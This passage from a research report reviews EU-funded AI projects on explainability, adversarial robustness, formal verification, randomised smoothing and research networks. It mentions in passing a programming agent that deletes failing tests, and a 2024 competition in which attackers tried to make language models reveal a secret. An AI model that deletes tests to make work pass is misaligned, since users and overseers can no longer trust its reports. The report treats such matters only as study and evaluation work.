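The project ran until March 2025, according to GSI's *TRUST-AI*. INESC TEC's *New tool will make Artificial Intelligence more explainable, transparent and reliable* lists three problems the partners worked on: treating tumours, choosing delivery times for online orders and forecasting the energy use of buildings. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* says that by September 2022 they had a prototype platform that could run algorithms in any programming language and let users edit formulas by hand. It calls the results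 in all three areas promising but gives no figures.

CORDIS's *Transparent, Reliable and Unbiased Smart Tool for AI* lists nearly 40 publications. Many are about evolving formulas, including one on models of tumour growth. Others, such as a case study of a Portuguese water company and a paper on a neural network that uses a single neuron, have little obvious connection to the project's goal.

One of TRUST-AI's main algorithms, GP-GOMEA, is older than the grant. Researchers at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, and Delft University of Technology described it in *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019). The algorithm learns which parts of a formula work well together and passes them on as a block. The project's researchers then improved how it chooses constants and balances several goals at once.

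GP-GOMEA is still in use. CWI still listed it among its software in August 2026, on its *GP-GOMEA* page, and GitHub's *gpg* page describes a modified copy that can run on graphics processors. Development also continued after the grant ended, with *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA* (2025). This does not show that anyone still uses the TRUST-AI platform, which was a separate and much larger piece of software.

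A formula is readable only if it is short. The developers' notes on *GP-GOMEA*'s GitHub page describe a sister algorithm that works well when users need high accuracy but produces formulas that are hard or impossible to interpret. *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA* calls the balance between accuracy and readability a key challenge even for GP-GOMEA, which limits the size of its formulas. TRUST-AI avoided the problem of unfaithful explanations, but this made the search harder and may have lowered accuracy.

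XMANAI was more of an engineering project. The Italian software company TXT e-solutions coordinated it. According to Sesana's *eXplainable AI in Manufacturing* (2023), it had just under €6 million and 15 funded partners. The partners built a platform to explain AI models to data scientists, engineers and managers in terms suited to each. CORDIS's *Explainable Manufacturing Artificial Intelligence* lists alpha and beta versions among the deliverables. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers work up to April 2023, mostly describes designs and expected benefits, such as lower costs and better products, without measurements.

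The project ended in April 2024, according to ETAG's *Explainable Manufacturing Artificial Intelligence*. By then the partners had been able to try the platform in industrial production for several months. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Black box AI* lists as one of the most important findings that the platform's open interfaces gave access to AI and worked with companies' own systems. This finding about connecting software is useful to a factory, but it does not show whether workers understood the explanations. The institute expected the results to improve industrial software, but outsiders would find any improvements hard to trace because companies seldom say which research project a feature came from. The project published its results on its website.

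### When an explanation is wrong about the model

LORE's decision tree imitates the black box's decisions without access to how the black box makes them. Suppose a bank's model uses only how long applicants have held their jobs. If the invented applicants with long employment also tend to have higher incomes, a tree that splits on income could predict every decision correctly and still give the wrong reason. The high agreement scores in LORE's tests do not rule this out, because they measure only whether the decisions match. In 2023, researchers in NL4XAI, an EU-funded doctoral network, published a way to evaluate whether imitations are faithful "beyond prediction similarity", according to CORDIS.

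The invented cases can also cause errors, because LORE replaces details without checking that they fit together. It might create a 19-year-old with a doctorate. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give age and education as an example. A model whose training data included no such person may give an almost arbitrary answer, but LORE still builds its tree from that answer as if it reflected the bank's policy.

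In the published tests, the group applied LORE's suggested changes and submitted the altered cases to the black box. The decision changed as predicted in 87% of COMPAS cases and 78% of German credit cases, so more than one in five borrowers could have followed the advice and received the same answer as before. An alternative method that searched for a single similar case with a different outcome did worse, at 80% and 31%. The 2022 version of LORE submits each altered case to the black box and discards those that don't change the decision as predicted.

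Different explainers can also give different reasons for the same decision. Guidotti and colleagues show the results of three methods for one German borrower:

| Method | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|
| LORE | Credit history, loan amount, no other debtors |
| LIME | Credit history, loan duration, single man; pulling the other way, bank account balance and instalments |
| Anchor | Credit history, loan duration |

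Only credit history appears in all three. The methods can disagree even when they all work correctly, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how much each feature pushes the decision in one direction, while Anchor searches for conditions that are nearly always enough to produce that decision. They also generate different artificial cases. Because the methods can disagree, companies can choose among them, and a bank that did not want to discuss sex or marital status could pick one whose explanation leaves them out.

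The best way to compare explainers is to test them on models whose workings are already known. In 2022 the Pisa group generated 1,400 artificial datasets, built a transparent model for each and treated it as a black box. The new version of LORE identified the relevant features more accurately than the other methods when the data had up to 16 features. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP, another popular method, on rule-based models and slightly worse on linear models. The test checked only whether an explanation included the right features, so a rule that correctly used income but gave the wrong threshold would still have scored well.

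### Whether explanations improve decisions

An accurate explanation of an AI decision may still not help the person using it. The XAI project tested explanations on more than 200 health professionals using the judge-advisor system, a method in which people usually give an answer, see advice and then decide whether to revise their answer. The study examined trust, but the project's final report does not say whether the professionals made better decisions.

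Trusting a program more can make decisions worse. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 85 of 100 cases and a program in 80. If the doctor follows the program in 70 cases chosen at random, they will be right in about 81.5 of the 100. If a persuasive explanation leads them to follow it in 90 cases, regardless of whether it is right, they will be right in about 80.5. Explanations help if they lead the doctor to follow the program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

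TRUST-AI's user studies were mainly about the explanations themselves. According to CORDIS, the partners studied how best to present them and had people evaluate different formats. In 2025, Domnich and colleagues from the project proposed using large language models to assess counterfactual explanations by human standards. That could make it easier to find explanations that people like, but such explanations may still mislead them. XMANAI ended in 2024 and the other two projects in 2025, so a larger trial in 2026 would have needed other funding.

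The wider field has the same gap. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 publications, 47 of them on transparency and explainability, and named investigations in real-world contexts as one of the main remaining challenges.

The Pisa group defends explaining black boxes from the outside on the grounds that many are already in use. Guidotti and colleagues call research on readable models very promising, but consider it too young to replace current systems. A court examining a bank's refusals has to deal with the model the bank used, and LORE requires only that the court can query it.

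This argument is convincing for existing systems but weaker for new ones. The ten data tables in the group's 2022 tests had between 4 and 23 features, and with so few, a small decision tree or formula has a good chance of making the predictions without a more complex model. The group designed LORE for such tables, not for large language models, which other researchers try to interpret by studying their internal workings.

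The defence is also stronger for counterfactuals than for reasons. The bank can check with one query whether the clerk would have got the loan with an income of 901. To check the rule about young clerks with low incomes, it would have to test many more applicants or use a certified explanation, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

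## What did the projects contribute to making AI robust?

EU-funded researchers worked on robustness mainly by looking for mathematical guarantees about how an AI system behaves when its input changes. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford used an ERC grant, FUN2MODEL, to develop ways to prove what a neural network does across a whole range of inputs. Members of ELSA, a network of excellence on secure and safe AI, extended a statistical method called randomised smoothing. Both groups built on techniques from outside the framework programmes.

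### How small changes fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single pixel was changed.

Most attacks make smaller changes to more of the input. Suppose a simple program looks for stop signs in pictures of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above 0. One photograph scores 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1,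 to −0.5, so the program no longer reports a stop sign, although a person would see the same picture.

Random noise of the same size, making each pixel lighter or darker by 0.01, would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because the changes would mostly cancel out. A developer who tested the program only with random noise would think it very robust.

This program is simple enough for the developer to calculate the worst case. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × ε, or 100ε. The photograph scores 0.5, so no attack that changes every pixel by less than 0.005 can succeed.

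### Testing by attack and proving a bound

Developers usually test a neural network by attacking it, searching for an adversarial example. Finding one shows that the network is not robust for that input, but finding none may only mean that the attack was too weak. ELSA's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), states that such tests typically overestimate robustness and that some attacks fail without the tester noticing. ELSA's members developed debugging tools to identify common failures of this kind.

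Formal verification tries to prove that no input within a defined region changes the decision. A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer.

Attacks and proofs together can narrow down how much change a decision can withstand. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the example of a "keep right" traffic sign, for which a search method proved that no change up to a distance of 1.463 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) would alter the answer. The best upper limit, which came from attacks, was about 3. The true limit therefore lies between the two, and a longer search could bring them closer together.

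### What FUN2MODEL's researchers proved, and at what cost

Proofs are harder for neural networks than for the stop-sign program because neurons switch on and off. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. One neuron calculates *a* + *b* and another calculates *a* − *b*, so neither can output more than 2. A later neuron adds the first neuron's output to three times the second's.

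The later neuron cannot exceed 6. It would reach 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 only if the sum and the difference were both 2, but the sum reaches 2 only when *b* is 1 and the difference only when *b* is −1. The true maximum is not known in advance, so a verifier has to calculate a safe upper limit.

| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Treat each neuron's range separately | 8 |
| Bound each neuron with straight lines that depend on *a* and *b* | 7 |
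| Treat ranges separately, but split *b* at −0.5 and 0 and take the worst of the three cases | 6.5 |
| True maximum | 6 |

If safety required an output below 6.6, splitting would prove it, but the first two methods could not. Modern verifiers use straight-line bounds and keep splitting where those bounds are too loose. Splitting can take a lot of computation because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 neurons can give about a million cases and 600 neurons a number with 181 digits.

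*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used these techniques to map which inputs in a region lead to a given decision, whereas a standard verifier only checks whether all of them do. The software calculates straight-line bounds for the whole region and keeps the part where the bounds guarantee the decision. It then splits the piece of the region with the most left to cover, calculates tighter bounds and repeats. This produces flat-sided shapes that contain only inputs leading to the decision. PREMAP can also produce outer shapes that contain all such inputs and possibly some others.

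The table shows results for the inner shapes. Zhang and colleagues targeted 90% coverage for the two smallest networks and 75% for the others.

| Task | Size of network | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 20 neurons | 94.5% | 1.1 seconds |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (average of nine networks) | 21 neurons | 90.8% | 10.8 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 layers of 64 | 75.5% | 31 seconds |
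| Guiding an aircraft towards a leader | 2 layers of 256 | 75.0% | 590 seconds |
| Reading digits when each pixel can change by 0.09 | 6 layers of 100 | 75.1% | 366 seconds |

An older method that finds the exact set of inputs took 53 minutes for parking and 106 minutes for the aircraft networks, and could not handle the larger controllers. PREMAP is therefore a large improvement, but on very small networks.

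Computing time also rises steeply with the size of the change. For the digit reader, PREMAP covered the whole region in about 3 seconds when each pixel could change by 0.06. At 0.09, it needed over a hundred times as long to cover three-quarters of the region. When an attacker could repaint a square of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre of the image, PREMAP covered the whole region in about 3 seconds. With a 4 by 4 square, it had covered only 43% after more than eight minutes.

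A proof that covers only some of a network's inputs can still be useful. In one test, an aircraft is climbing while another is below it and descending, so the correct advice is "clear of conflict". PREMAP proved in under six seconds that the network gives this advice in at least 90.8% of the input region. The network may also be right in the remaining 9.2%, but engineers would have to check. The percentage counts every combination of height, speed and time equally, but real flights cluster in some of them, so it may differ from the share of actual encounters that the network handles correctly.

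Both papers acknowledge funding from FUN2MODEL and ELSA. The ELSA money came "under UK guarantee", a scheme through which the British government funded UK partners while the country was outside Horizon Europe. The straight-line bounds come from earlier work, including the CROWN family of verifiers. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois, one of CROWN's main developers, is a co-author of PREMAP. The EU grants therefore paid for a new use of these bounds and for public software, but not for the bounds themselves.

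### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's neurons. Lecuyer and colleagues at Columbia University and Cohen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the method's foundations in 2019, outside the EU programmes. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the model classify them all and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the original model.

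It works because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. If the winning class had a large enough lead, it still wins. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change up to a distance R, the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

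- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which measures how strong it is.
- p_A is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that the model puts in the winning class.
- p_B is an upper bound on the share in the runner-up class.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A typical test image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an attacker within the radius could change a single value by up to 0.64, or every value by up to about 0.0016, which is less than half a brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

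More noise gives a larger radius if the vote stays the same, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Running more copies can also enlarge the radius, because p_A is a statistical estimate. If all 100 of 100 copies fall in the same class, the true share is at least 93.3% at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises to about 1.9, so a thousand times as much computing makes it about two and a half times as large.

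### Stable explanations

ELSA researchers applied smoothing to attribution maps, which explain a model's decision by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to it. Invisible changes to an image can alter the map completely without changing the decision, so a doctor might see a different part of a scan highlighted for no good reason.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to certify each pixel of such a map. The software marks a chosen share of pixels, such as the top 10%, as important and the rest as unimportant. It then adds noise to the image 100 times and draws a new map each time. If a pixel keeps the same label in more than 75% of the maps, with allowance for statistical error, the software certifies it. Otherwise it leaves the pixel uncertified. A threshold of 75% means p_A = 0.75 and p_B = 0.25, so with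 the paper's noise level of 0.15, the formula gives a radius of 0.10.

Earlier researchers had certified only a similarity score for the whole map, which could hide instability in an important region. The group built on an existing method for certifying segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Its new step was to treat an explanation as a segmentation with two labels, so that the existing proof would apply.

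The group tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, with 100 images that two of the classifiers recognised with high confidence. They measured three things:

- the share of pixels that they could certify
- whether the important pixels fell in the correct quarter of a grid of four different images
- how quickly the model lost confidence when they deleted the important pixels

RISE and LRP did best overall. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, while LRP traces the output backwards through the network. The group could certify almost no pixels of the original image for most methods that rely on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

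When the group instead looked at the network's last spatial layer, two gradient methods had the highest share of certified pixels. But their maps showed almost the same grid-like pattern every time and did no better than chance at picking out the right image, so an explanation can be certified as stable and still be useless.

ELSA partially funded the work, according to the acknowledgement, and the code is public. The certified radius is so small that an attacker could change only about 650 of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness step each and stay within it. The group tested only 100 images because sampling takes so much computation, and difficult images might give less stable maps.

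### Noise as protection for privacy

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) recounts that Lecuyer and colleagues derived their guarantee for smoothing from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, usually by adding random noise. This noise masks the presence of one patient in a dataset, much as the noise in smoothing masks a small change to an image.

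Noise added to protect privacy makes results less certain, and analysts need to account for it. Suppose a hospital estimates its patients' average blood pressure with a standard error of 1 unit, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The combined error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. An analyst who ignored the noise would report an error of 1, less than half the actual figure.

ELSA members worked on this problem for regression, which predicts a number from other data. In *ELSA*, a presentation about the network, Angelov lists *Noise-aware differentially private regression via meta-learning* (2024) by Räisä, Honkela and colleagues among its contributions. Their method accounts for the privacy noise and uses meta-learning, in which a model learns from many datasets how to analyse a new one. CORDIS reports that the network also widened its privacy research to foundation models and synthetic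 data, which imitates real records. Better methods can reduce the accuracy lost to privacy protection, but ELSA accepts in its agenda that stronger privacy will in most cases make a system less accurate, and can also conflict with fairness and transparency.

### Certification of large models in 2025 and 2026

Formal verifiers have become good at the problems researchers set them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. AI has made verifiers quicker to write, but the networks they can verify remain small.

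The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Only 18 problems used it, and some of those let the attacker change just one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. The competition's main transformer benchmark used two image models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which the α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept shallow and narrow. Smoothing can handle a transformer over a thousand times as large, such as the one in the ELSA study of explanations, which has about 86 million parameters.

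In the competition's language task, a separate language model turned each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorted the sentences into two classes. The verifiers checked only the small network.

Guarantees also come with lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. In the table, an image counts as proved if the model classified it correctly and α,β-CROWN showed that no permitted change would alter the answer. Changes are measured in brightness steps out of 255.

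| Classifier | Permitted change per pixel | Correct | Proved | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN could prove less about it. The wide network may not be less robust, because slow verification can make a better network look worse. If every unanswered case turned out to be safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

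Even a finished proof depends on the software that produced it. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can change the verdict in a case very close to the boundary. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. In the long term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

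Developers can get guarantees for much larger models if they design the network for the purpose. *LipNeXt: Scaling up Lipschitz-based Certified Robustness to Billion-parameter Models*, published in January 2026, describes one such approach, which uses a Lipschitz limit to cap how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. If changing the input by a distance of 1 can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 2 points, a lead of half a point guarantees that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than 0.25. The calculation takes almost no time, but developers have to build the limit into the network, so the approach does not help with existing models.

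Smoothing works with existing models, but it requires many runs, which is a problem when each run takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (2026) gives the number as thousands to tens of thousands per image, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) as tens to hundreds of thousands. The vision-language study examined how the guarantee shrinks with fewer runs, to make certification practical for models that answer questions about pictures. It covers changes to the picture but not to the text. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to a language model's input text, and describes earlier work of this kind as limited and computationally demanding.

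The EU was one of many funders in this field. The competition report acknowledges two companies, the German Research Foundation and several American agencies, including the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, but no framework-programme grant. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) acknowledges another ERC grant, VeriDeL, for funding two of its authors' work, and British or French funding for others.

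### What the guarantees do not cover

A robustness certificate shows that a model's decision stays the same, not that it is right. If a model misreads a speed limit of 30 as 80, a verifier can prove that it will still read 80 after any small change an attacker makes. In tests, researchers deal with this by counting only images that the model classifies correctly, but a car on the road has no correct labels to check against.

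The guarantees also cover only small changes. If fog brightens every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by 0.1, the distance from the original is about 39, or about 60 times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example, yet a person could still read the sign easily. ELSA's agenda describes a similar problem for a car that learned to recognise signs in one city in sun and rain, and then meets snow or drives in another city. To certify the model for snow, researchers would first need to describe mathematically how snow can change an image.

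Changes to language are even harder to measure as a distance, because inserting "not" changes one word but reverses the meaning. Kwiatkowska and Zhang report that models trained to withstand word substitutions still failed when researchers changed a sentence's syntax or meaning in other ways. They call for measures of robustness that reflect meaning, and say that certification remains limited to low-dimensional models. ELSA's agenda lists many of the same limits in similar words, but it is not independent confirmation, because Kwiatkowska and Zhang contributed to the robustness report behind it, according to the agenda's publication record (ELSA, 2023).

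Wrong goals are a different kind of problem, because a verifier can check only a property that someone has written down precisely. "The label stays the same up to a distance of 0.64" is such a property, but nobody has a formula for "the agent does what the user intended". A robustness proof for the programming agent that deletes failing tests might show only that the agent would still delete them if the user worded the request slightly differently.

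## What did the research networks and the shared AI platform leave behind?

ELSA is one of nine networks of excellence in AI and robotics that the EU has funded since 2020. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* puts their total cost at more than €100 million. The Commission also paid for a shared online platform and expected the networks to fill it with their tools and data. The clearest lasting result of the first grants is a doctoral programme in machine learning. The networks also report thousands of papers, though other funders must have paid for much of the work behind them. The platform is still online, but the Commission has said more about its contents than about its users.

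### Four networks and a coordinating project

The Commission thought European AI research was too scattered to compete internationally. Through the call topic *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* (CORDIS), it offered up to €12 million each for up to four networks and up to €2 million for a project to coordinate them. Each network had to agree on a research agenda, organise exchanges between labs, set up PhD programmes with industry and share new knowledge with labs outside the network. A network could give up to 20% of its grant to outsiders.

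Linköping University (2020) announced in March of that year that four research networks had won funding: TAILOR, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media. VISION was the coordinating project, and the total budget was €50 million. ELSA followed in September 2022 with about €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to ELLIS's *Major European AI/ML Conference organised by ELISE held in Helsinki*.

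| Network | Main subject | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | Combining machine learning, optimisation and reasoning | 54 partners |
| ELISE | Machine learning | 70 partners |
| HumanE-AI-Net | AI that works together with people | 60 listed participants |
| AI4Media | AI for media, society and democracy | 30 partners |
| ELSA | Security and safety of machine learning | 26 founding members |

The networks' sizes are only roughly comparable. ELISE's 70 partners include 23 that organised its activities, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. AI4Media also had 35 associate members, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. About 100 labs belonged to TAILOR's network without being partners in the grant.

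All of these groups drew on existing research communities. Members of CLAIRE, an association of European AI researchers, initiated three of the four winning projects, and its leader, Holger Hoos, coordinated VISION. ELISE and ELSA built on ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which links leading machine-learning groups. Some collaboration would therefore have happened without the grants, though probably less.

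VISION's partners organised meetings for the networks and did little research of their own. The networks' coordinators met quarterly, project managers and communications staff met monthly, and other meetings covered industry, doctoral training and research agendas. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* also credits the partners with a common visual identity for the networks and a prototype interactive map of European AI research. They produced a manual for running small-grant calls, with template contracts and instructions for evaluators, so that each network did not have to write its own.

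### What a network pays for

Much of the money went to activities that ordinary research grants cover only in passing, such as planning. According to CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, TAILOR's partners wrote a 2022–2030 roadmap for research on trustworthy AI and held workshops with people from the public sector, transport and healthcare. The networks then combined their plans into a joint agenda. Its 2024 edition names nine research challenges and adds safe and reliable foundation models as a priority. The AI, Data and Robotics Association, which represents industry and researchers in a partnership with the Commission, used the agenda in its own roadmap for EU funding. Researchers in the networks thus helped set priorities for funding calls they could later apply to.

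The networks also paid for travel. TAILOR's Connectivity Fund covered research visits of one to twelve months between a lab in TAILOR and one outside it, in either direction, according to TAILOR's *Visit AI Labs across Europe*. It also paid for workshops, but only for participants from outside TAILOR. AI4Media funded 88 exchanges through a programme for junior researchers, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. ELSA has a mobility fund for doctoral students and more experienced researchers.

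The networks reached companies mainly through small grants. AI4Media received more than 150 proposals and divided €1 million among 20 projects, an average of €50,000 each. ELSA gave twelve start-ups and small firms €60,000 each, according to *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025). These grants totalled €720,000, about 7% of ELSA's initial funding. In the first round, ELSA chose six firms from 81 applications, a success rate of 7%. This is lower than the 11.6% Reillon found for the early years of Horizon 2020, where the grants were usually far larger.

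HumanE-AI-Net organised much of its research as microprojects, in which people from different disciplines worked together on a specific problem. CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* describes one on pancreatic surgery, in which software projects images of a tumour and the surrounding tissue into glasses the surgeon wears while operating. Another aimed to estimate air pollution from existing data, without expensive roadside sensors. Researchers in a third worked on a chatbot to help migrants fill in official forms.

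ELSA focused more on benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods. Its platform has been running since June 2023. Researchers download a dataset for one of six use cases, submit their results and see how they compare with others on the same measures. Angelov lists a related dataset from a 2024 competition in which attackers tried to make language models reveal a secret.

### TAILOR's grant and its joint papers

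More than 130 organisations applied to join TAILOR. Its coordinator, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, said the organisers considered quality but also wanted a broad range of expertise and representation from all of Europe. They ended up with 54 partners in 20 countries. The grant was €12 million, according to the University of Bologna.

An equal split would have given each partner about €222,000, or €74,000 a year over the three years originally planned. The project ran for four years, until August 2024, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *H2020*. If the extension brought no extra money, the average falls to about €56,000 a year. If TAILOR had passed the full 20% on to outsiders, each partner would have had about €178,000 for the whole period.

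The coordinator, large labs and companies received different shares, so these averages give only a rough sense of scale. An average partner could perhaps employ one doctoral student but would have needed other money to run a research group, so the grant was better suited to connecting existing groups.

By February 2022, after 18 months, TAILOR had reported more than 100 scientific articles, according to CORDIS. More than 50 were in what it called A-level venues. More than 14, or about one in seven, had authors from two or more partners, which is few for a network whose purpose was collaboration.

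There are good reasons not to judge TAILOR by that number alone. The pandemic prevented the project from meeting in person throughout the period. Many papers that appeared by early 2022 must have been started before the partners had worked together for long, and some probably before the grant began. The Connectivity Fund paid for links between partners and outside labs, so a paper that came out of a visit would count as joint only if a second partner was also involved.

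The number of partners also matters, because 54 partners form 1,431 possible pairs. Fifteen papers with two partners each would connect at most 15 of those pairs, or about 1%. Even ten times as many such papers would leave most pairs without a joint publication.

A higher share would not prove that the grant caused the collaboration, because some of these labs had worked together before. A fair test would count joint papers by the same partners before and after September 2020, then compare the change with that among the many similar labs that applied to join TAILOR but did not become partners.

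### From a hundred papers to four thousand

CORDIS still showed TAILOR's 18-month figures in September 2026, two years after the project ended. The European Commission reports close to 4,000 publications for the first generation of networks as a whole.

That total is surprisingly high. AI4Media reported just over 430 papers. If TAILOR had continued at its early pace for all four years, it would have finished with about 270, leaving some 3,300 for ELISE and HumanE-AI-Net. TAILOR probably published faster once people could travel, but even 1,000 papers from TAILOR would leave nearly 2,600 for the other two. The networks may well have used different rules for which papers to count. A network that included any paper by its members would report far more than one that included only papers naming its grant.

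The cost per paper also implies that national research councils, universities and companies paid for a large part of the work. The €50 million budget comes to €12,500 for each of the 4,000 papers, enough to pay a doctoral student for a few months but not for the research behind a typical paper. The budget also had to cover exchanges, small grants, summer schools and administration.

ELSA provides a better comparison with TAILOR because both published figures for their first 18 months.

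| | TAILOR | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| Partners or founding members | 54 | 26 |
| Public funding | €12 million | about €10 million |
| Average per member | €222,000 | €385,000 |
| Articles after 18 months | more than 100 | more than 120 |
| Articles per member | about 1.9 | about 4.6 |

ELSA had fewer members, with more money each, and reported more papers. But it also started after the worst of the pandemic, with groups that ELLIS had already selected for excellence in machine learning, a field where researchers publish quickly. So the table can't show that small networks are more productive than large ones.

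By June 2025, more than 220 papers acknowledged ELSA, according to Engel. Acknowledgement is a clear rule for counting papers, but it includes work that ELSA only partly funded. Angelov counts more than 200 publications, 80% of them in top-tier venues, compared with about half of TAILOR's early articles. Neither network defines the category it uses. Many of ELSA's papers appeared at a few large conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, which almost any machine-learning researcher would call top-tier, while work on optimisation or reasoning is spread across more venues. Neither Engel nor Angelov gives a share of joint papers, so ELSA's figures are weak evidence of whether its members worked together.

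### The AI-on-demand platform

The shared platform is older than the networks. It began in 2019 with AI4EU, a project to create an online platform for exchanging AI tools and resources across Europe. The EU invested €20 million in the project, according to the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*.

AI4EU's partners also worked on ethics. They set up an observatory on the consequences of using and misusing AI, and shortened the expert group's assessment list into a quick check for applications in the platform's catalogue (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector*). Developers could use the check to find out which requirements mattered for an application before sharing it.

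In its 2020 call topic, the Commission wanted the platform to be the networks' "backbone", a one-stop shop for AI resources in Europe and a mark of quality. The networks were to make all their tools and algorithms available through it. AI4Media contributed about 200 items, and HumanE-AI-Net posted the results of its microprojects. TAILOR also used the platform to advertise its Connectivity Fund.

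Further grants continued the platform's development. Partners in I-NERGY, an EU project on AI for energy, added services to it. In 2022 the EU opened a call under the Digital Europe Programme to deploy it. Pelekis and colleagues name DeployAI as the project that took over from AI4EU. The platform's full cost is therefore well above the first €20 million, but it is spread over several projects, some of which also did other work.

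The European Court of Auditors looked at the platform, along with testing facilities and other infrastructure, in its 2024 audit of EU spending on AI, and recommended improving access to such infrastructure. In its reply, the European Commission conceded that its efforts might seem not to have produced visible progress, but said that new functions allowed the platform to offer more than 193,510 AI assets. It argued that such a platform grows in steps and becomes more attractive as it grows.

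Very few of those assets can have come from the excellence networks. AI4Media's 200 items are about 0.1% of the total. If the other three networks had each contributed as many, the four would account for about 0.4%. The Commission attributed the large number to new functions, which suggests that the platform had started to list material from other websites. A good search tool for such material could save researchers time, but the datasets and models would exist without it.

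An asset count also measures what the platform offers, not how much people use it. In defending the platform, the Commission gave no figures for visitors, downloads or returning users, and it expected the benefits to appear over the following months and years. Usage figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so it is impossible to say whether those benefits appeared. Researchers already had GitHub for code and Hugging Face for models and datasets, so they would need a reason to visit another site.

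Some of the AI-on-Demand Platform's catalogue may need correcting. Its entry *TAILOR* dates the project from September 2021 to August 2023, but the project ran from September 2020 to August 2024. The entry gives the end date from before the project was extended, and its start date is a year late. One entry proves little about the rest, but TAILOR was among the projects that were supposed to make the platform a reference.

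### What continued after the grants

ELISE left the strongest institution, the ELLIS PhD programme, which it helped establish. During the project, the programme recruited 434 doctoral students and postdocs, more than twice the target of 200, from over 8,000 applicants. Their 296 advisers came from 132 institutions and companies in 17 countries. According to CORDIS, the programme would continue after ELISE ended in August 2024. Angelov later reported 1,500 applicants to the doctoral and postdoctoral programme, over a third of them in ELSA's subjects.

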